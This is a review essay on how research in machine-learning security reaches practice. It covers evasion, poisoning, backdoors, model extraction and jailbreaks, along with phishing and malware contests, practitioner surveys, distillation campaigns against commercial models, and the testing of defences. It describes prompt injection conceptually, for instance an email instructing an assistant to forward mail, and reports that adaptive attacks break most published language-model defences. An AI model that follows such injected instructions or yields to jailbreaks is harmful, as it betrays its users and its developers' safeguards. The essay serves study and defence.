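# How research on machine-learning security and privacy reaches practice

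## What the field studies and what it means to reach practice

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. For instance, a training algorithm given many emails labelled as spam or legitimate produces a model that sorts new mail into the same two classes. Such a model can fail even when its programmers made no mistake, because it relies on statistical patterns in its data. An attacker can tamper with the data or look for inputs where those patterns lead to a wrong answer. The field also covers privacy, since a trained model can reveal facts about the people whose records were used to train it.

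Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,354 papers in the field posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. It is harder to say how much of this work has changed products people use, partly because a change can take several forms.

### The main attacks

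An *evasion attack* changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Spammers do this when they misspell words that trigger spam filters or pad a message with harmless words. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers use the term most often for photographs with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

A *poisoning attack* happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the data to change what the model learns. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, the Google researcher Elie Bursztein (2018) described groups that reported masses of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A *backdoor* attack is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker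 chose.

*Model extraction* means reconstructing all or part of a model from its answers. A spammer who could put enough test messages through a spam filter might build a copy of it, then test new wording on the copy without the filter's operator noticing. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has had cancer. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, is a defence against membership inference.

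Language models, the models behind chatbots, brought two more attacks. A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in role-play. In *prompt injection*, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in content that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. Usage varies, so readers may need to check who the attacker is in a given paper. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" prompt injection for instructions that the user types.

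### Threat models

Calling a model secure means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual four parts: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

An early poisoning experiment illustrates these. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker's goal was to make the filter discard so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off. The attacker knew little beyond the victim's language. The attacker's capability was limited to sending mail that the filter would later train on, always as spam, and choosing the body of each message but not the header. Given these limits, the strategy was to fill the messages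 with ordinary words so that the filter would learn to associate them with spam.

With 101 such messages against a training set of 10,000, or about 1 per cent, SpamBayes misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. That percentage somewhat understates the scale of the attack, because the messages were very long. At 2 per cent of the mail, they held more than six times as many words as the original training set. The researchers also tested an attacker who could guess much of one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker knew the most about the message, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

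Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, put the four parts into one expression. Let $\theta$ stand for the attacker's knowledge: the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, each known exactly or only guessed. Let $\Phi(D)$ be the set of all versions of some attack data $D$ that the attacker is able to produce, and let $A$ measure how well a version serves the goal. The best strategy is then

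$$D^\star \in \arg\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} A(D', \theta).$$

For evasion of an image classifier, $D$ is a single image $x$ whose true class is $k$. Writing $s_l(x')$ for the classifier's score for class $l$ on the altered image $x'$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'} \Big( \max_{l \neq k} s_l(x') - s_k(x') \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}.$$

The attacker tries to raise the score of the best-scoring wrong class as far above the right class's score as possible, while keeping the altered image within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. A larger $d_{\max}$ means a stronger attacker, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy over a range of values rather than reporting it at one.

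Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, a *black-box* attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs, and a *gray-box* attacker is somewhere in between. White-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers make them mainly to test against the worst case. However, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may not exist in the real world.

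### The model and the system around it

SpamBayes was a convenient target because it relied only on machine learning to filter spam. Nelson and colleagues noted that SpamAssassin, another filter of the time, used the same kind of learner as only one part of a broader strategy. That makes SpamAssassin a *machine-learning system*, meaning a product or service in which a trained model is one component among others, such as filters, rules, rate limits and human review.

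Gmail's spam filter is a much larger system. Bursztein described two classifiers working side by side, one linear and one based on deep learning, together with a reputation system and other methods that he chose not to name. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, listed signals that don't depend on a message's wording: the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users do with the mail. A spammer who finds wording that fools the deep-learning classifier still has to get past the other defenses.

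Google has changed both Gmail's spam classifier and the rules for sending mail to Gmail users. In the classifier, it replaced the component that turns text into numbers with RETVec, which its researchers built to cope with misspellings and look-alike characters. Google (2023) reported that spam detection improved by 38 per cent over the baseline and false positives fell by 19.4 per cent. In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from everyone who sends mail to its users. The number of unauthenticated messages reaching them fell by 75 per cent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Gmail has been stepping up its rejection of mail that breaks its sender rules since November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. The percentages measure different things, so they do not show which change had the larger effect, but a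 study of the classifier alone would miss the authentication rule.

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The system checks whether a script performed an action, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, whether its activity looks like a normal user's, and only then whether the content breaks the rules. The deep-learning models that academic papers typically attack are in that last layer. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer stopped them.

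More components also mean more places to fail. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model let an invalid input through, the next had to work on data outside its valid range, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. They also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs may therefore be better protected even if its model is just as vulnerable.

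### A short history

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, though newcomers often date it to 2014, when adversarial images became famous. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear classifier and leave the message readable. In 2005 real spammers began to put their text inside images, and when filter makers responded with text recognition and signatures of known spam images, the spammers added random noise to the pictures. The first poisoning attacks date from the same decade, against software that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and against spam filters (2008).

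The field turned to deep learning in 2013 and 2014, from two directions. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025 per cent of samples. They attributed this to the model's nonlinearity. Biggio and colleagues then evaded nonlinear models, including neural networks, by following the gradient, the direction in which a model's output changes fastest. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image-recognition networks learn, rather than to study security, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the object or the background, but found almost imperceptible ones. Their result set off a rush of research, much of it on small pixel changes. That problem is well defined: the attacker wants a wrong label, no pixel may change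 by more than, say, 8 steps out of 255, and the score is accuracy on a test set. Even so, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that it remains largely unsolved.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, attention moved to language models, where many problems are much less neatly defined. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition and that an attacker can type anything. From about 2024 developers increasingly turned language models into *agents*, programs that act on their own towards a goal someone else has set. When a chatbot fails, the result is mostly bad text. *Agent-Fence* (2026) notes that a compromised agent can misuse its tools, leak secrets or run up costs. Defences for agents are still scarce in some areas. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of security work on agents that search the web and compile reports,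 found that only 14.7 per cent of the works it covered aimed mainly to propose a defence, and that 55.9 per cent ran their tests on simulated or offline data.

### What counts as reaching practice

A research finding can reach practice in at least five ways:

1. A company changes one product. RETVec in Gmail is an example.
2. The maintainers of a software library make a defence the default, so that everyone who installs the library gets it without having to decide anything. An optional function is weaker, and a proposal weaker still. In April 2008 the developer Justin Mason sent the abstract of the SpamBayes attack to that filter's mailing list, in a message headed *interesting paper* (2008). He had not seen spammers use a very similar attack that researchers had described four years before, but thought one of the proposed defences might be worth adding anyway. So the research had found the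 right readers, which is some way short of changing anybody's filter.
3. A company adds a test that a model must pass before release. Bursztein recommended keeping a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier has to handle correctly before launch.
4. A standards body or a legislature writes the finding into a document. These differ a great deal in force: the NIST taxonomy states that its guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirement.
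5. Engineers redesign the system so that an attack does less damage even when it fools the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities among others, argues for this approach to agents: treat the model as untrusted, and have separate software enforce limits on what it can do.

Adding these together would give a meaningless total, because one change to Gmail affects billions of people, while a clause in a voluntary standard may affect nobody. The same finding can also be counted more than once. Google both put RETVec into Gmail and released it as open-source software, and we can't tell from the Gmail deployment how many outside developers adopted it. The five also support different conclusions. A release test is evidence that a company looks for an attack, but not that it can stop it, and a product fix may block one version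 of an attack where a redesign would contain many.

Any count will also miss what companies don't disclose, and some of that secrecy is deliberate. Bursztein advises designers of abuse filters to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and a published description of a defence is a kind of feedback. Rando and colleagues observe that developers of closed language models may patch them as new attacks appear, often without reporting it. An outsider who finds that last year's jailbreak no longer works cannot tell whether the company adopted a published defence, blocked that particular prompt or retrained the model for an unrelated reason.

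The public record therefore probably understates how many defences are in use, especially at large companies that attackers probe constantly. It may also make the defences it includes look more effective than they are, because companies choose which results to announce and how. For instance, Google announced RETVec's gains over a baseline without giving the baseline's detection rate.

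## Research assumptions compared with deployed systems and real attackers

Critics of adversarial machine learning often complain that researchers study attackers who rarely appear in practice and systems that nobody runs. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues noted that most papers call a neural network robust if it still classifies a certain share of altered test inputs correctly, and that it was unclear what this meant for a real deployment. In December 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues went further. They argued that real attackers beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics and have little need of the gradient-based methods common in the literature. They based this on industry case studies and a review of 88 papers.

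### Facebook, a phishing detector and two contests

The Facebook case shows how a deployed system can limit what an attacker learns by probing. Research on black-box attacks usually assumes a single classifier that returns "block" or "allow" for as many posts as the attacker submits. At Facebook, the first of the four layers described earlier detects automation, so it cuts off rapid querying before the content classifier runs. The layers also share information. If the fake-account detector flags an account with low confidence, the system can lower that account's rate limit instead of blocking it. Another component then chooses whether to respond to a malicious post by banning the user, removing the content, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting. Two identical posts can get different responses, so an attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the post helped.

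One of the paper's reviewers objected that somebody uploading a forbidden image behaves much like the millions who upload ordinary ones. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that professional spammers want money. Very few people buy fake sunglasses from a spam post, so the spammer has to post a great deal, which the activity layer is designed to detect. A patient spammer who imitated ordinary users might get past this layer but would earn little. This is a good argument about commercial spam, but it applies less to someone who needs only one post to succeed, such as a person harassing a particular victim.

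For the next case, the researchers searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples. The detector uses several image classifiers to spot pages that imitate well-known brands. They restricted the search to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

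The 100 evasive pages used simple tricks. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Another tactic was to leave something out, and 16 pages lacked the name and 13 lacked a logo. The counts for all the tactics total 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and the researchers thought it unlikely that the phishers had computed gradients to create any of them.

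They also admitted that they could not prove it, since a screenshot doesn't show how the attacker arrived at the page's design. The method would also tend to miss the best attacks, because a page that made the detector confidently wrong would never have reached the pile of uncertain pages, and people looking at screenshots can miss very small changes. Crude tricks are therefore enough to confuse a commercial detector, but we don't know how many better attacks it missed.

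The last of the three main cases is a contest from 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could query the detectors as often as they liked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked these teams by how few queries they had used.

| Place | Queries | Last submission | People | Person-days |
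|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | day 42 | 2 | 84 |
| 2nd | 343 | day 41 | – | – |
| 3rd | 608 | day 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | day 42 | – | – |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. By that measure the winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, were almost twice as efficient as the person in third place. But they took 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed contestant's 12 (the paper puts it at eight times). These figures count calendar days rather than hours worked, and 84 is probably too high, because the winners waited to see how others did and submitted nothing until day 31. Counting only from that day gives them 22 person-days, which is still nearly double 12. The fourth team apparently automated its attack, so its 9,982 queries may have taken very little effort.

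The contest's scoring shaped these results. The winners wrote that they first considered copying the detectors with a standard method that needs many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. A real phisher has no such leaderboard, but a system like Facebook's does penalize attackers for querying too much, so the contest's rule had some basis in practice.

Complicated systems are not necessarily safe. Apruzzese and colleagues describe another contest, held in 2020, in which some contestants built malware detectors and others tried to evade them. The winning detector combined signatures, machine learning and a layer meant to notice attackers probing it. It stopped 77 per cent of the malware in the attack round. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, using the old trick of hiding malware inside another program.

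### What the papers tested

The review covers the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 72 per cent focused on attacks, 89 per cent considered only deep learning, and 63 per cent ran their tests on images. Only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are certainly active. About four-fifths attacked a model without building any of the system around it, and 27 per cent did not mention cost.

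Only 20 per cent of the papers experimented on real machine-learning systems, and none of those systems was like Facebook's, where the attacker cannot see the model's output directly. This leaves a large gap in the research, though an understandable one, because companies rarely let outsiders test such systems.

Research concentrates on deep learning, but many companies still use older methods, such as decision trees, on tabular data. Some of these methods have no gradients, so published attacks and defences that rely on gradients do not apply to them.

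Inconsistent terms can also make it hard for practitioners to tell whether a paper's attack is relevant to them. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose white-box attacker knows the training data and another whose white-box attacker doesn't. A third paper gave its attacker nearly the same knowledge as the second but called the setting gray-box. They recommend that papers drop the box labels and state what the attacker knows about each component of the system.

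Between 2019 and 2021, the share of papers using images fell from over three-quarters to half, and more papers limited what attackers knew or how often they could query. The review leaves out machine-learning conferences, so its findings may not hold for the whole field.

### How much access outsiders get

Case studies can't tell us how common each kind of access is. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see or change in one of their projects (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and attribute inference (working out a general property of the training data).

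For each of the six attacks, some practitioners reported the access it needs. Such access was common for three of them. Outsiders had enough access for black-box evasion in 34.6 per cent of cases, model extraction in 35.3 per cent and membership inference in 37.3 per cent. But papers often assumed that attackers had more access than practitioners reported.

| What the attacker needs | What papers assumed | What practitioners reported |
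|---|---|---|
| The model itself, for white-box evasion | Full access | 4.1% give outsiders this access |
| Training data to alter | 10–30% of the data, in 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers | At most 10.7% take that share from public sources |
| Queries for black-box evasion | 100–1,000, in 8 of 11 papers | 4.8% set a limit in this range |
| Queries for model extraction | 100–100,000, in 25 of 40 papers | 12.2% set a limit in this range |

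The assumption that attackers have white-box access to the model fails most clearly. Three-quarters of the practitioners said that outsiders could not access the model, and only 7.7 per cent had made it public. The next weakest assumption is that attackers can access the training data, since 71.6 per cent said that outsiders had no access to theirs. However, attackers can often interfere indirectly. At least 42 per cent of that group took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it. Almost half of all the practitioners also fine-tuned models made by somebody else, which can already contain a backdoor. Tampering with a small share of the data can be enough, since the SpamBayes attack needed only about 1 per cent of the training messages.

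Practitioners tended to allow no queries (36.5 per cent), fewer than 100 (about 15.5 per cent) or an unlimited number (15.6 per cent). Few set a limit in the range that most papers need, but an attack that takes 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. Including those with no limit, about 29 per cent of practitioners allowed at least 100 queries. An attack that needed only a handful could work on the systems of up to 44 per cent of practitioners, which is a good reason to look for such attacks.

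These numbers are rough. About a fifth of the practitioners left the questions about queries and data sources blank, the sample is skewed towards Europe and North America, and Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6 percentage points. They excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the survey provides little information about companies that build on someone else's chatbot. Practitioners could also report only the forms of access they knew about. Access had no significant correlation with practitioners' knowledge of security. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model or the application instead.

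### When a crude attack pays better

Even an attacker with plenty of access may not bother with a sophisticated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter exchange from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why. He wrote that computing an adversarial example takes little effort, and that most of the effort goes into engineering a tool that produces many different ones with no common pattern for defenders to recognise. He expected Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale.

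A small example with invented numbers makes the argument concrete. Suppose a phisher can send $N$ pages before defenders learn to block the method. Each page costs $c$ to send, gets through with probability $p$, and earns $V$ if it does. Developing the method costs $F$ up front. The expected profit is

$$N(pV - c) - F.$$

Let $V$ be \$20 and $c$ be \$1. The crude method, blurring logos, costs \$200 to set up and works 30 per cent of the time. The sophisticated method costs \$10,000 and works 60 per cent of the time. If defenders catch on after 1,000 pages, the crude method earns \$4,800 and the sophisticated one \$1,000, although the latter is twice as good at evasion. With equal sending costs, the sophisticated method (s) beats the crude one (c) only if

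$$N V (p_s - p_c) > F_s - F_c,$$

which here means lasting for at least 1,634 pages.

| Change to the example | Crude profit | Sophisticated profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$4,800 | \$1,000 |
| Defenders take 5,000 pages to catch on | \$24,800 | \$45,000 |
| Crude pages get through only 5% of the time | –\$200 | \$1,000 |
| The sophisticated tool costs \$1,000 | \$4,800 | \$10,000 |

The value of the target matters too. If a single page could earn \$1 million, doubling the chance of success would be worth \$300,000, and an attacker would readily buy a \$10,000 tool to do it. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the two sides of the Twitter exchange were misunderstanding each other because they had different attacks in mind. Berlin was thinking of mass attacks, while researchers often think of a subtle attacker with one target.

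The argument also assumes that attackers know their costs and odds, which they may not. It explains only how attackers behave against today's defences. The third row of the table suggests that once defenders can deal with blurred logos, phishers have a reason to try something better.

### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Researchers defend worst-case assumptions partly because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything about it also holds against anyone who knows less and can do no more. Passing a test against last year's phishing pages doesn't show that a defence will hold against other attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this principle for research, but they object that companies have limited budgets and reasonably begin with the attacks they see.

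Secrecy is also a weak defence. Since the 1880s, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs in assuming that the enemy knows how the system works. An employee may leak a model's design, or the company may publish the model. An attacker who has neither can practise on a copy and hope that the attack also works on the original. A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper thought it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to design one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, but thought it unfair to reject a paper merely because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge.

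It does not matter very much whether real attackers compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by making random changes and keeping the ones that work best. Gradients reduce the number of trials by identifying the parts of the file that matter most. A defender can therefore use a gradient attack to quickly find weaknesses that someone else might find slowly by trial and error.

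That reply is strongest where an attacker can make many attempts and see the results. In network intrusion detection, outsiders usually can't, and they can't freely alter the features a detector examines because those features constrain one another. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) therefore judges gradient attacks impractical there. It also repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever having used one, but this comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others and is not new evidence from 2026.

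### Counting attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, which held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. They found two reports by searching for "evasion" and six by searching for "adversarial machine learning". These counts exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

The database has grown since, to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The most recent breakdown, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), covers 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 that involved companies with a published policy on AI flaws. Model theft and adversarial examples still accounted for less than 10 per cent of these incidents, while toxic content and false information accounted for 47 per cent. By contrast, attacks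 on models, such as adversarial examples, poisoning and extraction, accounted for more than half of the study's sample of security papers.

But the database depends on journalists and volunteers, who hear about a chatbot's offensive answer much sooner than about a filter that let something through. Piao and colleagues point out that a company may quietly fix a technical flaw or never detect the attacker. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) also found that AI security incident reporting still lacked practical standards. The low counts are therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, but they don't suggest that hidden attacks are common.

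Collections of real-world attacks can also overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

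In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used a much larger collection of 6,639 records to check a list of risks that they help run for OWASP, a software-security community. About 29 practitioners had voted prompt injection the most important risk, but it ranked twelfth in the records, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Overall agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90 per cent interval ran from –0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

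Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection and that few attacks succeed. A simpler possibility is that the records miss successful attacks. All but 342 of the records come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and may not include a one-time attack on a single company's assistant. For data poisoning, the records were so uninformative that the final ranking relied on the vote alone.

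### Attacks since 2025

The clearest recent evidence of real attacks on models concerns extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a normal technique when a company uses it on its own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using it on Claude. Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world, though it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups.

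In September the US government named six Chinese companies, including those three. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say the companies got in through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The same month OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract the reasoning that its models keep out of their final answers. The operators manipulated the model's interactions until it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. These accounts all come from the accusers, but they agree on the method.

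This case gives some support to both sides of the argument. Researchers had studied model extraction for years, and even their large query budgets turned out to be modest. The attackers used 16 million exchanges, 160 times the 100,000 at which Grosse and colleagues began their highest band. Limits on each account would not have helped much, since the average was only about 670 exchanges per account. But the attackers mostly used a simple method on an enormous scale, as the cost argument predicts when an attack offers a cheaper and faster route to a leading model.

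Defenders have raised that cost. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, and it would not include harvesting that the company fails to detect.

It is less clear how AI agents have affected the cost of sophisticated attacks on models. If Berlin was right that the expense lies in the engineering, agents that write software should reduce it. In the phishing example, cutting the price of the sophisticated tool from \$10,000 to \$1,000 lowers the break-even point from 1,634 pages to 134. However, the attacks on record use AI against ordinary targets, not against models. Google saw attackers use AI to gather information, write convincing phishing messages and develop malware. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI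 directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) adds that some malware requested new code from Google's Gemini model while running. These uses of AI make the crude route cheaper too.

Crude attacks already cost almost nothing, so agents can reduce the cost of sophisticated attacks by more. That favours sophisticated attacks, unless defenders also use agents to recognise new methods sooner. If defenders blocked each method after 100 pages instead of 1,000, the phisher using the crude method would earn \$300 and the one using the \$1,000 tool would earn only \$100.

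## How defences are tested and why few hold up

Designers can show that a defence works only by ruling out every input an attacker might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas a single input that gets past it shows that it fails. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and add that other researchers quickly found most papers proposing defences against adversarial examples to be wrong. A company that reads about a promising defence should therefore ask how its designers tested it.

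### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate: run the model on a few hundred test inputs and count the correct answers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Take $n$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, a classifier $f$, and a limit $d_{\max}$ on how far an attacker may move each image. Robust accuracy is then

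$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x':\, d(x_i,x')\le d_{\max}} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts only if the classifier gets every permitted version of it right. There are too many versions to check them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ versions, a number with more than 3,700 digits.

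Testers run an attack instead. An attack $a$ picks one permitted version $a(x_i)$ of each image, which gives the accuracy

$$R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i].$$

Because $a(x_i)$ is only one of the versions that the minimum covers, $R \le R_a$. If a model keeps 60 per cent accuracy under an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60 per cent and could be zero.

Running several attacks can tighten this bound if the tester scores them image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 images out of 100. Reporting either attack alone gives a bound of 60 per cent. But if they succeed on entirely different images, an attacker who tries both will fool the model on 80, and the bound drops to 20 per cent.

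Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack, because an attacker searches for failures deliberately. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

For some defences, researchers can prove that no change within the limit alters the model's answer. Such a proof gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, which attacks cannot provide. However, it usually covers only a specific set of test images and does not cover new images that customers upload. In 2019, the proof methods mostly worked on networks designed for them, and the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness.

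### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence. These tests tend to make new defences look stronger than they are, because researchers developed and tuned the attacks against older defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets.

Many image attacks follow the model's gradient, and some defences process the image in a way that makes the gradient useless, an effect called *gradient masking*. These attacks then stall and measured accuracy rises, but adversarial examples still exist and other search methods can find them. Testers can check for this by comparing attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients has less information, so if it does better than one that does, something is probably wrong with the test. Something is probably also wrong if an attack can't reach a 100 per cent success rate even with no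 limit on how much it can change the image.

Researchers have repeatedly broken published image defences in batches. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018 and that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. The paper puts the total at over thirty peer-reviewed defences and lists gradient masking and similar effects as the most common cause of false claims. This checking is slow, and the 2018 team spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them.

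Under the 2019 guidelines, which came between these two re-evaluations, designers should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break it themselves. A defence may rely on a secret, as encryption relies on its keys, but only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The guidelines also apply to attackers. Someone who changes an image by more than the defence's stated limit hasn't broken the defence, though they have learned something useful.

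Designers should also report how well the model performs when nobody is attacking it, because a company may not accept any loss of ordinary accuracy if attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, gives a recent example of this trade-off. Under adaptive attack, a rival defence began to reject more of the agent's actions, so fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

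The guidelines end with a long checklist, which Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow mechanically. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to static tests, often reusing attack prompts that had worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 language-model defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

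The re-test assumed attackers with plenty of computing power because it was meant to find out whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need to break it. A defence that fails under these conditions may still deter an attacker with fewer resources. But the original near-zero rates didn't measure the resources needed either, so a buyer would have learned little from them. The re-test also doesn't rank the 12 defences, since it used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences.

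Static testing also remains common for agents. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most work on agent defences had not considered adaptive attacks.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that more careful testing would not solve everything, because security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models.

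Researchers no longer agree on how to define a successful attack or a permitted one. Some research assumes that the attacker can retrain the model. This would be absurd for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to be wrong. In privacy research, it is similarly unclear what would show that a book was in a model's training data. A model might be able to summarise much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia without having trained on the book.

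These problems are harder to solve for text than for images, partly because good attacks are harder to find. With images, an algorithm that follows the gradient reliably finds better attacks than a person does. Text can't be changed in tiny continuous steps, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found better jailbreaks than algorithms did. Thorough tests were therefore expensive, because they needed skilled people. Designers of defences also can't rely on proofs as they could with images, because a proof can only cover a bounded set of changes.

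Evaluation is difficult because researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Using a model as the judge can also inflate the scores of particular defences. If a defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, it will block almost exactly the answers the judge would have marked as harmful, and its score will be nearly perfect even though it may miss every harmful answer that the judge misses.

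Prompt injection avoids some of this, since a tester can check whether an agent sent an email that it shouldn't have. But the tester first has to build a realistic environment with an inbox and tools, and each new task adds to the work.

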